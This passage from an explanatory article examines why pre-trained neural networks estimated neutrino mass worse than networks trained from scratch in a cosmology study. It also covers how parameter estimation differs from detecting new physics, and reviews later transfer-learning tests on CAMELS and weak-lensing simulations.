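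It also helps to explain the local non-Gaussianity result. The effect of fNL on the power spectrum resembles that of σ8, so the pre-trained network's rule for σ8 must be wrong there too. But σ8 is the same in all of those simulations, so any variation in the network's estimate of it is an obvious error. The network only has to make that estimate constant, rather than separate two parameters that both vary.

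### What the SHAP plots show

To see which parts of the marked spectrum their networks used, Krishnaraj and colleagues applied a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It divides each output into contributions from the inputs:

output = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₇₉

Here φ₁ is the contribution of the first value of the spectrum, and so on. Each contribution is the change in the network's output when information about that input is included, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs. If the network were a weighted sum of independent inputs, each input's contribution would be its weight times the input's difference from its average. In the toy model, an unusually high y would raise the estimate of s before fine-tuning and lower it afterward.

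Krishnaraj and colleagues compared a network pre-trained on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations with one fine-tuned on 50 neutrino simulations, where the damage was greatest. They describe these changes:

| Parameter | After pre-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| σ8 | High power at short wavelengths raises the estimate | High power at short wavelengths lowers it, and long wavelengths matter more |
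| Mν | Not estimated | High power at short wavelengths raises the estimate |
| Ωm | Depends on short wavelengths and, in an oscillating pattern, on long ones | Depends somewhat less on short wavelengths; the long-wavelength pattern is much the same |

The reversal for σ8 and the shift towards long wavelengths closely match the toy model. They are good evidence that the network had to change its rule for σ8, but weaker evidence that this change caused the larger errors. In the toy model, the reversed sign belongs to the correct rule, so even a perfect network would show it. Testing the cause requires a comparison with a network trained from scratch on neutrino simulations, preferably all 1,400, which the study does not include. If that network also showed a negative contribution at short wavelengths, the reversal would be a sign of successful learning, and the larger errors would have to come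 from the fine-tuned network learning the new rule inaccurately.

Attributions to individual inputs are also uncertain when the inputs carry similar information. Raising σ8 changes many neighbouring values of the spectrum together, and a network can spread its weights among them in many ways that work about equally well. Massara and colleagues found that random scatter is much less correlated between values of the marked spectrum than between those of the ordinary spectrum, which helps, but changing a parameter still shifts many values together. A network fine-tuned on 50 examples may also have learned chance patterns in those examples.

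The sign for Mν is harder to explain. Krishnaraj and colleagues write that neutrinos suppress power at short wavelengths. High power there should therefore lower the estimated neutrino mass, yet in the fine-tuned network it raised the estimate. The paper reports both facts without reconciling them.

The toy model reproduces the reported sign for Mν only because m raises the signals in it. If m lowers them instead, so that y = 2s − m and z = 2s − 0.2m, the correct rule for m becomes m = 1.25(z − y), and a high y lowers the estimate of m. The correct rule for s does not change and still gives y a negative weight, so the reversal for σ8 is consistent with neutrino mass either raising or lowering the signals.

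One possible reason is that the usual expectation of suppressed power may not apply to the marked spectrum. Philcox and colleagues found that this spectrum mixes scales, so its value at one wavenumber does not describe clustering at that scale alone. *Cosmological Information in the Marked Power Spectrum of the Galaxy Field* (2022) notes that different marks emphasise different parts of the large-scale structure and may have different degeneracies. The direction of the neutrino effect could therefore depend on the mark.

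Alternatively, the network may have hardly learned to estimate Mν. The errors plotted for the marked spectrum reach about 0.08 eV², which is what a blind guess would give. If the fine-tuned network's error was close to that, its response to short wavelengths could be left over from the old rule for σ8. Averaging the marked spectra of existing Quijote simulations with the same σ8 and different neutrino masses would show whether neutrinos raise or lower the short-wavelength values. If neutrinos lower these values, the fine-tuned network probably had the sign at least partly wrong.

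### Other possible explanations

The overlap between neutrino mass and σ8 can explain why the pre-trained network starts with a bad rule. Whether it then does worse than a network trained from scratch also depends on the training procedure, so other explanations are possible.

The 0.001 limit on learning rates in fine-tuning is an obvious possible cause, but a rate of 0.001 is not necessarily too low. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Training continues for 50 epochs without improvement before it stops. With 50 simulations and two batches per epoch, that is 100 steps, so at a rate of 0.001 a weight could move by up to about 0.1, which is more than the typical size of a starting weight in a layer with 500 inputs. At the lowest allowed rate, 0.000001, a weight could move by only about 0.002 in the maximum of 2,000 steps, so the network would hardly change. The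 study does not report which rates the search selected.

Even at a suitable rate, training may stop too close to where it started. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, study an explicit version of this pull. Their method minimises the squared error on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights:

squared error + α × (distance from the pre-trained weights)²

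The constant α sets the strength of the pull. In the toy model, with the error averaged over simulations, an α of 0.024 would leave about half of the slowly learned error but only about 3% of the quickly learned error. Even a mild penalty can thus preserve the slowly learned error, which is the one that matters. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Yoon and Li that found negative transfer when a similar pull was too strong. Krishnaraj and colleagues used no such penalty, but low learning rates and early stopping can have a similar effect. This would be consistent with their explanation, because the overlap between the parameters would make the starting rule wrong and the short training would keep the network near it.

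How the networks were chosen could also contribute to negative transfer. The training error covers all six parameters, and the search presumably selected networks by the same total error. A pre-trained network might quickly reach a low total by improving h and ns, and training might stop before the network had separated σ8 from Mν. If so, giving σ8 and Mν more weight in the error could reduce the negative transfer without changing the pre-training.

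*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) suggests a different mechanism. It proves that transferred weights can hurt performance when the two tasks share only a very weak signal, because the weights grow large during pre-training and then amplify noise in the new data. This does not fit the neutrino test well, since σ8 has a strong effect in both sets of simulations. But thousands of ΛCDM examples may still cause a related problem by teaching the network to rely heavily on small differences within the spectrum, which neutrinos then disturb. If so, longer or larger pre-training might do more damage. The JCAP study plots results for several amounts of pre-training but does not discuss whether the damage grew with the amount.

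The ΛCDM and neutrino simulations use different starting methods, which could also slightly disturb the pre-trained rule if the marked spectrum is sensitive enough to the difference.

Finally, the result may be partly due to chance, since the damage was clearest with around 50 simulations and the study reports no independent repeats. Confusing σ8 with Mν makes both estimates wrong at once, so the fact that both became worse is not two independent pieces of evidence. Repeated fine-tuning might still give fairly consistent results. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that small disturbances during training generally affect fine-tuned networks less than networks trained from random weights. But this depended on the tasks, and transfer from a set of images with 100 categories to one with ten was more stable than the reverse. At least one later test with other simulations and networks found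 no negative transfer, which makes it more important to know what the damage depends on.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of the necessary tests can use existing simulations. Quijote contains 500 simulated universes at each of three neutrino masses (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 eV), all with the same σ8 and with the other parameters at their baseline values. The 500 extra baseline universes that start in the same way as the neutrino runs would also be useful.

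| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained networks mistake neutrino effects for σ8 | Apply them, before fine-tuning, to the universes with fixed σ8 and different neutrino masses | The σ8 estimate drifts as Mν rises, and drifts further with the marked spectrum |
| The change in starting method disturbs them | Apply them to both kinds of baseline universe | The estimates differ although neither kind has massive neutrinos |
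| Fine-tuning is too slow or too short | Use the same range of learning rates as for training from scratch, and train for longer | The damage shrinks |
| The search selects the wrong networks | Select them by their errors on σ8 and Mν | The damage shrinks |
| Pre-trained weights are too large | Shrink the weights before fine-tuning | The damage shrinks |
| Chance | Repeat everything with new subsets, pre-training runs and random weights | The gap changes sign between repeats |

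The test in the first row would show only that the starting rule is wrong. To test whether that rule causes the damage, one could pre-train networks on the same ΛCDM simulations but leave σ8 out of the training error. The networks would still learn about the other four parameters, but training would no longer directly reward them for estimating σ8 from short wavelengths. If they then estimated Mν at least as well as networks trained from scratch, the old rule for σ8 would be the likely cause. If the damage remained, the cause would probably be the fine-tuning procedure or something else learned from ΛCDM.

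One could also vary the strength of the supposed cause. Massara and colleagues tried 125 versions of the marked spectrum, which differ in their sensitivity to neutrino mass. For each version, a forecast like the one above gives a limit on how far σ8 shifts when neutrinos are ignored, and the pre-trained networks give the actual shift. Fine-tuning a network on each of a dozen versions would show whether the damage grows with that shift. The current evidence compares only two inputs, the ordinary spectrum and one marked spectrum, which differ in many other ways.

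## Estimating a known parameter versus detecting an unknown effect

Much of the news coverage presented this loss of accuracy as a failure to discover new physics. According to Gizmodo, the AI relied on what it had already learned and so missed "potential clues that hinted at physics beyond the standard model". Tech Times' *Transfer Learning Slashes Cosmology AI Costs* (2026) reports that pre-trained networks "misclassify neutrino mass as a known clustering parameter". In the headline of Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence learned the laws of the universe*, the AI "struggled to identify new physics". InternetUA's Ukrainian-language *Штучний інтелект прискорює пошук нових законів Всесвіту* (2026) goes furthest, claiming that the networks lose the ability to notice entirely new laws of physics.

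The publisher's publicity was milder. The headline "To discover new physics, AI may need to 'unlearn' the old one" appears three times in the list of press coverage kept by SISSA Medialab, which publishes JCAP, suggesting that it came from the press release. In the paper, Krishnaraj and colleagues write that pre-training "may also bias representations" in ways that hinder discovery "if not carefully safeguarded". In the abstract, they write only that it may "hinder learning new physics", which is closer to what they tested. Bayer was similarly careful when he told Gizmodo that one needs to understand when carried-over knowledge helps "and when it might mislead".

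### Three different tasks

A search for new physics can involve parameter estimation, model choice or anomaly detection. For a universe with massive neutrinos, they differ as follows:

| Task | Question | What the training data must include | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimation | How large is the neutrino mass? | Universes with many different, labelled masses | An estimate far from the true mass |
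| Model choice | Do massive neutrinos fit better than ΛCDM or modified gravity? | Universes from each of these theories | The wrong theory |
| Anomaly detection | Could any of the known theories have produced these data? | Universes from the known theories only | No alarm, or a false one |

Model choice and anomaly detection can both use a quantity called the evidence. This is the probability that a theory M gives to the data x, averaged over the theory's parameters θ:

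p(x | M) = ∫ p(x | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Researchers choose between models by dividing the evidence for one theory by the evidence for another, but they detect anomalies by comparing a theory's evidence on the real data with the values it usually gets on data simulated from that theory. ΛCDM can therefore have higher evidence than every alternative tested even when the data are anomalous, because all the theories tested may fit badly.

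Cosmologists already treat estimating known parameters and detecting unknown effects as separate problems. The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a public competition, has one phase for estimating parameters and another for detecting data unlike the training set, each with its own scoring and baseline methods. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) uses the detection phase as a benchmark and states that the test maps come from simulations with a different parameter distribution from the training set. *Conditional variational autoencoders for cosmological model discrimination and anomaly detection* (2025), which deals with the cosmic microwave background, lists model discrimination and anomaly detection separately in its title.

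Krishnaraj and colleagues tested only parameter estimation. Every network that had to estimate a neutrino mass had trained on at least 50 or so universes labelled with their true mass, and was scored only on squared error. Hayadan repeats a comparison with a medical student who meets a rare disease that resembles a common one. To match the study, the student would have already examined at least 50 or so labelled cases of the rare disease and would have to estimate its severity in each new patient. Detecting an unknown effect is a different problem, comparable to that of a student who has never heard of the disease.

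Estimating a parameter can lead to a detection when one theory is a special case of another. Here, ΛCDM is the case in which Mν is zero, so an analyst could ask whether the data rule out zero. That requires a threshold, such as the value that estimates exceed in only 5% of universes with massless neutrinos. The false-negative rate would then be the share of universes with massive neutrinos whose estimates fall below the threshold. The study sets no threshold and reports no false-negative rate.

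### From a worse estimate to a missed discovery

The claim that pre-training makes AI miss new physics depends on four premises:

1. Pre-training changes which features of the data the network uses.
2. As a result, the network estimates a new effect less accurately if it resembles a known parameter.
3. A less accurate estimate amounts to a missed discovery.
4. The same happens with effects that never appeared in training.

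The SHAP plots are reasonable evidence for the first premise, even without a comparison with a network trained from scratch.

The second premise holds for the marked power spectrum with few neutrino simulations, but not for equilateral non-Gaussianity or modified gravity, which also overlap with σ8. These two are weak counterexamples because the networks could barely estimate either effect. Still, they limit the conclusion to saying that resemblance to a known parameter can cause trouble, which is a weaker claim than the headlines imply.

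The study provides no evidence that the less accurate estimates would have led to missed discoveries. A squared error is the same whether an estimate is too high or too low by a given amount. A network would miss massive neutrinos only if its mass estimates were too low, while estimates that were too high could produce a false discovery. The paper does not report the direction of the errors.

Even a large error need not affect detection. Suppose that one network's mass estimates scatter around the truth by 0.2 eV, and that another has the same scatter but always returns 0.1 eV too much. The other network's mean squared error is 25% higher (0.05 instead of 0.04 eV²). But an analyst who sets each network's threshold using simulated massless universes would detect a mass of 0.5 eV about 80% of the time with either, because the constant error shifts the estimates and the threshold equally. If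 the same increase in squared error came from extra scatter, the detection rate would fall to about 72%. So the same loss of accuracy can be harmless or harmful. (These figures assume bell-curve errors and ignore the limits on the network's output.)

The study did not test the last premise, which concerns effects that never appeared in training. The damage grew as the number of neutrino simulations fell, but this trend can't be extended to zero simulations, because neither kind of network would then have a trained output for neutrino mass, and there would be no estimates worth comparing. Tech Times nevertheless describes pre-training as a liability whenever the aim is "to detect something genuinely new", and extends this to any science that searches beyond a standard model, including particle physics at the Large Hadron Collider. Krishnaraj and colleagues say only that their analysis "could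 inform" such work.

### A network with no output for neutrino mass

A hypothetical case is closer to what the headlines describe. Suppose a network trained only on ΛCDM is given the power spectrum of a universe with an Mν of 0.3 eV. It has five outputs, one for each ΛCDM parameter, so it can only describe this universe in ΛCDM terms. It might return a slightly low ns, a slightly wrong σ8, or some mixture of changes. Every value would lie within the training range, so the analyst couldn't tell from the five numbers that anything was missing.

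Traditional methods share this limitation. A cosmologist who uses them to fit ΛCDM gets values for ΛCDM's parameters, whatever the universe contains. But a traditional fit usually comes with a check of how well the best-fitting curve matches the data. The network in the study returns only parameter values, so someone would have to add that check.

One could do this with existing Quijote simulations:

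1. Use the pre-trained network to estimate the five parameters of each test universe.
2. Predict the ΛCDM power spectrum for those parameters, and adjust them slightly to get the best match.
3. Measure the remaining mismatch, χ² = (x − x̂)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − x̂), where x is the measured spectrum, x̂ is the predicted one and C describes the random scatter between universes.
4. Choose an alarm level that only 5% of ΛCDM universes exceed, using the baseline runs that start in the same way as the neutrino runs.
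5. Count how many universes with neutrino masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 eV exceed it.

These steps would measure how often a ΛCDM analysis overlooks neutrinos, but not whether pre-training makes this more likely. To test that, one could train two networks on the neutrino simulations, one pre-trained on ΛCDM and one from scratch, and use both to look for modified gravity. The modified-gravity universes all contain neutrinos too, so the extra force would be the only feature neither network had seen in training. If the pre-trained network flagged fewer of these universes at the same false-alarm rate, that would be direct evidence for the claim in the headlines.

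### Why some universes cannot raise an alarm

No detector can catch every new effect. Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, call a simulator misspecified if no choice of its parameters reproduces the process behind the real data. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, so they can be confident that a simulator is wrong only if their observation falls where the simulator produces practically no data. An observation inside the simulated range could have come from the simulator, even if a different process produced it.

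Whether a universe counts as inside the range depends on the measurements. In the toy model of short- and long-wavelength signals, ΛCDM universes always have equal values of y and z, anywhere from 0 to 2. A universe with massive neutrinos had y = 1.4 and z = 1.08. Each value alone is within the ΛCDM range, but they differ by 0.32, which ΛCDM does not allow. This universe stands out clearly if random scatter in the difference is typically 0.05, but if the scatter is 0.3, the difference could easily be chance.

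If a new effect changes the data in exactly the same way as a known parameter, even perfect measurements of the same quantities cannot reveal it. Suppose that a neutrino universe produces the same data with the same probabilities as a ΛCDM universe with a different σ8. Any test that wrongly flags 5% of those ΛCDM universes will also flag 5% of the neutrino universes. Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, make the same point about gas processes that mimic changes in σ8. They call it a fundamental limitation of every such method and recommend combining observations that respond differently to gas processes and σ8.

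Near-matches are more common, and they are easier to detect if one knows what to look for. Massara and colleagues' forecasts allow a rough comparison between a targeted search for neutrino mass and a general test for any mismatch. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the targeted search detects a mass 1.64 times the forecast error about half the time. For the general test, with 79 values and five fitted parameters, χ² averages 74 in ΛCDM universes and exceeds 95 in 5% of them. A neutrino mass adds (Mν / forecast error)² to the average, so it has to be about 4.6 times the forecast error to be detected half the time.

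| Input | Mass that a targeted search detects half the time | Mass that a general test detects half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spectrum, all matter | 1.4 eV | 3.8 eV |
| Ordinary spectrum, without neutrinos | 2.3 eV | 6.4 eV |
| Marked spectrum, all matter | 0.03 eV | 0.08 eV |
| Marked spectrum, without neutrinos | 0.8 eV | 2.3 eV |

These figures are idealised, partly because the effect of neutrinos does not grow linearly with their mass up to several eV. But they suggest that a general test of the ordinary spectrum would rarely detect any neutrino mass in the simulations, which stop at 1 eV. The marked spectrum of all matter should reveal much smaller masses, so it is the more promising input for detecting neutrinos as an anomaly, although it is also the input that caused negative transfer.

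### Networks that sort universes by theory

Mancarella, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Seeking New Physics in Cosmology with Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network to choose between cosmological models and included a class for unfamiliar data. The network takes the power spectrum at four points in cosmic history, with the noise expected from a survey like Euclid's, and sorts it into one of five classes: ΛCDM, f(R) gravity, dark energy that changes over time, a gravity theory with an extra dimension, and "random". The researchers filled the random class by adding made-up features to spectra from the known theories. They computed all the spectra with a fast program, so they could use 18,475 per class without running a full simulation for each.

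In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution over values instead of a single number. The software draws new weights each time it passes a spectrum through the network, and the spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the classification is. If no class has an average probability above 50%, the spectrum stays unclassified. The network classified 94.9% of its test spectra correctly. A version with only two classes, ΛCDM and everything else, reached 95.8%.

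Mancarella and colleagues also measured how strong an effect has to be for their five-class network to detect it. Averaged over noise, the network gave a 95% probability of something other than ΛCDM once the size of fR0 reached about 10⁻⁷. Krishnaraj and colleagues' networks could barely estimate fR0 over a range 3,000 times as large. Differences in the data probably explain most of that gap. Mancarella and colleagues used shorter wavelengths, four points in cosmic time instead of one, no massive neutrinos, and ΛCDM parameters that stay close to their measured values.

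The researchers then tried effects that were absent from training, including a change in the growth index γ, which describes how fast structure grows and is about 0.55 in ΛCDM. For a spectrum with a γ of 0.52, the network gave ΛCDM a probability of only about 5% and favoured no other class. This is a small example of a network responding to an effect it had not trained on. The researchers also converted a landscape painting into a grid of 100 by 4 grey values and imprinted it on a power spectrum. The network put this spectrum in the random class with 100% probability. A network that output only the five ΛCDM parameters would have returned reasonable-looking values for it.

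The γ result depends heavily on the narrow range of the training data. By a rough calculation, lowering γ to 0.52 strengthens present-day clustering by about 1%, the same as raising σ8 by 0.008. In the training spectra, σ8 had a standard deviation of only 0.004, so a shift of that size was already unusual. In the Quijote simulations, σ8 runs from 0.6 to 1.0, and the same shift would not stand out. Using spectra from four times in cosmic history also helps distinguish the two parameters, because γ mostly affects recent growth while σ8 changes the clustering at all four.

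A follow-up with massive neutrinos comes closest to the thought experiment. In *Classifying Modified Gravity and Dark Energy Theories with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Thummel, Bose and colleagues (2024) added neutrinos and the effects of gas to the spectra and still reached 95.1% accuracy. When they left both out of the training spectra for the known theories but kept them in the test spectra, accuracy fell to 50%, and the network put most spectra in the random class. They take this as a sign that the random class can flag unknown physics. This reading is generous, because they had built that class from spectra that did include neutrinos and gas. As they point out, this explains the result, since the network could have learned that the effects of neutrinos and gas belong to the random class. A fair test would have to remove those effects from the random class too.

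In another of their tests, the network could choose only between ΛCDM and f(R) gravity. When trained without neutrinos, it misclassified ΛCDM universes with neutrinos as f(R) gravity. Including neutrinos in the ΛCDM training spectra almost eliminated this error. The unfamiliar effect had caused a false detection of a different theory, whereas the headlines were about missed physics.

Numerical methods can also cause false alarms. A network trained on spectra from one standard formula classified every spectrum from a more accurate program as random, including those from ΛCDM, because the difference between the two methods outweighed the differences between the theories. For real observations, a class for unknown physics is therefore only as reliable as the simulations of known physics.

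### Measuring how unusual the data are

A more direct approach is to learn how often known physics produces each kind of data. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues first train a network to condense a map of matter or gas into 40 numbers that are useful for estimating parameters. They then train a normalizing flow on these numbers. A normalizing flow is a network that transforms a bell-curve distribution into a more complicated one and can calculate the probability density at any point. The flow estimates the evidence for a map, which is the probability density of its 40 numbers under the physics used in training. If the density is unusually low, the map is unlike the training data.

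The method also indicates the scales at which a theory fails. The researchers blur the maps by different amounts and give both networks the blurring strength as an input. If a map looks normal when heavily blurred but unusual when sharp, the theory and the map disagree in the small details.

The test used three sets of simulations from the CAMELS project, each modeling star formation and black holes differently. One set, Astrid, represented known physics and provided 13,500 training maps. The other two, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, represented the real universe, with 405 maps each. The score was a map's average percentile among Astrid maps, which should be about 50 if the sets are indistinguishable.

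| Maps | IllustrisTNG, sharpest maps | SIMBA, sharpest maps |
|---|---|---|
| All matter | About 45 | About 20 |
| Gas | Below 20 | Below 20 |

For heavily blurred maps of all matter, SIMBA scored above 50, so the method clearly located the disagreement at small scales. But a single map at the average percentile of 20 would not be suspicious, since a fifth of Astrid's own maps score lower. The evidence comes from the number of maps. SIMBA's 405 maps come from 27 independent simulations. If each simulation counts as one measurement, chance would typically move the average by about 6 points, so SIMBA's 30-point drop is convincing, while IllustrisTNG's 5 points for all matter could be chance. The researchers suggest that a survey could get a similar benefit by dividing its volume into many smaller regions.

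The errors in Ωm and σ8 generally grew as the maps became more unusual, but a higher alarm did not always mean a larger error. For gas, the parameter estimates were considerably worse for IllustrisTNG than for SIMBA, even though IllustrisTNG looked more like the training data.

Using 40 numbers instead of the full map makes this method better at protecting parameter estimates than at finding new physics. The first network learns to keep what helps it estimate the known parameters, so it may discard a new effect that doesn't influence those estimates. Working with the full map avoids this. *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (2025) compared several ways of spotting the effects of gas in maps from a simulated survey, using maps of dark matter alone as the known case. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues report that a flow that models the whole map consistently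 outperformed the others.

### An anomaly in real galaxies

Pierre and colleagues used real observations of more than 100,000 galaxies from the Baryon Oscillation Spectroscopic Survey (BOSS). An earlier analysis had trained networks to estimate the five ΛCDM parameters, using 20,000 simulated galaxy catalogues based on the Quijote simulations. It summarised each catalogue with 3,677 numbers that describe structure at different scales and how those scales are related.

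The first check applied the networks to catalogues from other simulators, where the true parameters are known. The estimates of σ8 were biased, so the networks had learned something specific to the simulator they were trained on. The second check compared several networks that perform equally well on simulated data. Such networks should give similar estimates for an observation that resembles their training data, but not necessarily for one that doesn't. For the BOSS galaxies, they gave substantially different probabilities for Ωm and σ8. A simple projection of the data confirmed that the real observation lay outside the region covered by the simulated ones.

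The check for disagreement would be easy to add to the JCAP study, which already kept the ten best networks for each result. If the ten ΛCDM networks disagreed more about neutrino universes than about ΛCDM ones, that would be a warning sign. But agreement would prove little, because all ten might have learned the same wrong rule for σ8.

Pierre and colleagues did not conclude that they had found new physics, because any of the many approximations in galaxy simulations could explain the mismatch. To remove the mismatch, they first dropped every number for which two simulators differed by more than one standard deviation, just under half of the total. They then trained another network to transform the remaining numbers so that the real observation fell within the simulated range, while keeping as much information about the parameters as possible. Afterwards, the networks agreed much better,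 and the analysis gave an Ωm of 0.32 and a σ8 of 0.80, each with an uncertainty of 0.02.

This is a sensible way to get reliable ΛCDM parameters, but the transformation suppresses whatever makes the observation unusual, including a mismatch caused by new physics. Anyone looking for new physics would have to examine the mismatch before removing it and check whether a better simulation of ordinary galaxies could reproduce it.

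## Later tests with other simulations and networks

Krishnaraj and colleagues, whose networks return single estimates from noise-free data, expect "qualitatively similar conclusions" for normalizing flows that predict the full posterior. They also name galaxy surveys and gravitational lensing as observations to try next. Bayer told Gizmodo that the team also plans experiments with "galaxy formation uncertainties, survey masks, and noise". (A mask marks the parts of the sky where a survey has no usable data.)

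Other studies, some slightly older, cover much of this list. They all find that pre-training reduces the number of simulations needed. They provide much less evidence about negative transfer, because none of them starts with a network that already estimates some cosmological parameters and trains it to estimate another as well.

### From fast simulations to full ones

In October 2026, Yamamoto and Bayer tested how well networks transfer from fast, approximate simulations to the CAMELS simulations. The fast program, FastPM, computes gravity on a grid and moves the particles in a small number of large time steps. They simulated 10,000 universes with 20 steps each and another 10,000 with 200 steps each. The 20-step runs have too little power at all wavelengths, while the 200-step runs come much closer to a full calculation of gravity. Neither includes gas.

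Their network first condenses the power spectrum and then uses a normalizing flow to produce a posterior for Ωm and σ8. The input extends to wavelengths of about 1.3 Mpc/h, ten times shorter than in the JCAP study. They fine-tuned it separately for three kinds of CAMELS spectrum, using between 10 and 700 simulations, and scored it by

NLTP = −average of log q(θ | x)

where q(θ | x) is the probability density that the network gives to the true parameters θ after seeing the spectrum x. A lower score is better. To measure the saving, they compared how many simulations each network needed to reach a score of 1:

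| CAMELS spectrum | Share of the usual CAMELS runs needed, with 2,000 fast runs | Share needed with the best larger pre-training set | Cut in total computing time, with 2,000 fast runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter in gravity-only runs | About 10% | 5% | 8.8 times |
| Dark matter in runs with gas | 15% | 7% | 6.8 times |
| All matter in runs with gas | About 20% | 15% | 4.7 times |

The last column includes the time spent on the fast runs. In the gravity-only case, training from scratch took about 70,000 CPU hours of simulations, or 280 CAMELS runs. An 8.8-fold saving reduces that to about 8,000 hours. The 2,000 fast runs took about 2,000 of those hours, which leaves roughly 6,000 for fine-tuning, enough for 24 CAMELS runs. With gas, the fast runs take up an even smaller share of the computing time, because all 2,000 together take less time than a single CAMELS run. This is much more favourable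 than transfer from ΛCDM to massive neutrinos, where the two kinds of run differ far less in computing time.

In one setting, pre-training took more computing time than it saved. The 10,000 runs with 200 steps took about 95,000 CPU hours, more than the 70,000 needed to train from scratch on gravity-only runs. The same set did save time for the spectra with gas, and it gave the best final accuracy. With 400 or more CAMELS runs, networks trained from scratch and those pre-trained on 20-step runs levelled off at a score of about 0.7 (lower is better), while networks pre-trained on 200-step runs reached 0.5 for gravity-only spectra and 0.6 for the others.

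The headline savings are less impressive because a score of 1 is easy to reach and the simulated boxes are small. Both parameters run from −1 to 1 after rescaling, so a network that assigned equal probability to every combination, regardless of the data, would score log 4, or about 1.39. If the posterior were flat, a score of 1 would correspond to narrowing the possible combinations of Ωm and σ8 to about 68% of the original area, and the best score of 0.5 to about 41%. The boxes are only 25 Mpc/h across, not much wider than the spheres that define σ8, so their spectra cannot determine the parameters very precisely.

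The totals also leave out the 100 validation runs. Adding them to both sides of the gravity-only comparison gives about 33,000 CPU hours with pre-training and 95,000 without, so pre-training reduces the computing time by a factor of about three instead of 8.8. With a smaller validation set, the factor would be between those two values.

The earlier paper *Simulation-Efficient Cosmological Inference with Multi-Fidelity SBI* (Thiele, Bayer and Takeishi, 2025) suggests that training on fast and full simulations together works somewhat better than simply reusing the weights. It also moved from FastPM to full simulations, using the Quijote ΛCDM set that Krishnaraj and colleagues later used for pre-training. Thiele and colleagues estimated all five ΛCDM parameters from 79 values of the power spectrum, with 10,000 fast runs and between 100 and 1,000 full ones. In their method, an extra network learns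 to convert a condensed fast spectrum into its full counterpart, and an added term in the training error favors agreement between the final network and one trained only on fast runs. The method consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning, mostly when full simulations were scarce, though Thiele and colleagues call the improvement moderate.

Krishnaraj and colleagues mention this line of work as a possible way to improve their results. It might not help with neutrinos, because rewarding a new network for agreeing with one trained only on ΛCDM could preserve the older network's rule for σ8.

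### Gas as a stand-in for new physics

Black holes and exploding stars push gas out of dense regions. This feedback weakens clustering at short wavelengths, which a network could mistake for a lower σ8. Yamamoto and Bayer therefore thought that pre-training on simulations without gas might cause negative transfer, as had happened with massive neutrinos, but they saw none. Pre-training still helped, though it helped least with the spectrum of all matter, which gas affects most.

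This only partly tests the problem in the JCAP study, where the neutrino networks had to estimate the neutrino mass itself. The CAMELS runs vary four feedback parameters, but the network estimated only Ωm and σ8, so it had to allow for feedback without measuring it.

Like the total error in the neutrino test, the score also combines Ωm and σ8, so a large enough improvement in the Ωm estimates could hide worse estimates of σ8. The input was the ordinary power spectrum, which caused no negative transfer with neutrinos either. Ωb, h and ns are also fixed in these simulations, so the network had fewer ways to misinterpret an unusual spectrum.

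A fuller test could use the existing CAMELS simulations. Each run comes with its true feedback parameters, so researchers could extend the network to estimate them, then compare the error in each parameter with and without pre-training. Repeating this comparison with a marked spectrum would closely resemble the neutrino test, with feedback as the new effect.

*Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, the 2025 study that moved from gravity-only maps to maps of dark matter in simulations with gas, already provides some evidence for individual parameters. Feedback varied there too, and pre-training greatly reduced the errors in both Ωm and σ8, which the study reports separately. Before fine-tuning, the pre-trained networks performed very poorly on the new maps, so what they had learned was clearly wrong for universes with gas, but it was a better starting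 point than random weights. A wrong starting rule is therefore not enough to cause negative transfer. This supports the idea that the damage with neutrinos depended on something more specific, such as how the network had learned to recognise σ8 or how long it could train afterwards.

### A mock lensing survey

The most realistic test so far comes from a gravitational lensing study published in June 2026, *Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference* (Saoulis, Lin and colleagues). It imitated KiDS-Legacy, a data set from the Kilo-Degree Survey. Its mock observations include the survey's mask, noise from the random shapes of galaxies, errors in the galaxies' estimated distances, and the tendency of galaxies to line up with the matter around them. They omit the effects of feedback on the matter, so they cover only part of the uncertainty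 about galaxy formation.

For pre-training, the researchers made about 100,000 mock surveys from random density maps. These maps have a realistic power spectrum, taken from a formula, but they were made without simulating gravity and contain no real clumps of dark matter. For fine-tuning, the researchers used the 590 full gravity simulations in the Gower Street set, with 60 held back for testing. They cut 20 survey-shaped pieces out of each simulated sky and gave each piece four different versions of the noise and other observational errors, so every simulation supplied 80 mock surveys. Sixty simulations therefore provided 4,800 training and validation examples, compared with 50 training examples from 50 neutrino simulations in the JCAP study.

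The network takes the power spectra and the lensing maps as input and produces a posterior for nine parameters: the five of ΛCDM, the dark energy parameter w, the neutrino mass, and two that describe how galaxies line up. Averaging nine fine-tuned networks gave reliable posteriors with only 60 simulations. The researchers estimate that pre-training reduced the number of simulations needed by about a factor of ten. This seems fair, because their largest set for training from scratch had 530 simulations, nearly nine times as many, and gave weaker constraints than the pre-trained networks with 60. The estimate also counts the simulations used for validation, unlike the figures in the two power spectrum studies by Bayer's groups.

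The study found that with few full simulations, the fine-tuned networks were overconfident, giving posteriors that were too narrow, which single estimates cannot show. The random maps used in pre-training allow slightly tighter constraints than the full simulations do, and the networks appear to have carried this over. A single network needed around 100 simulations to lose this bias. The 2025 map study found similar overconfidence with fewer than about 800 maps. Yamamoto and Bayer, however, found that with 10 or 25 CAMELS runs, pre-trained networks were generally less overconfident than those trained from scratch. The saving from pre-training was therefore similar for single estimates and full posteriors, as expected, but the width of a posterior needs to be checked separately.

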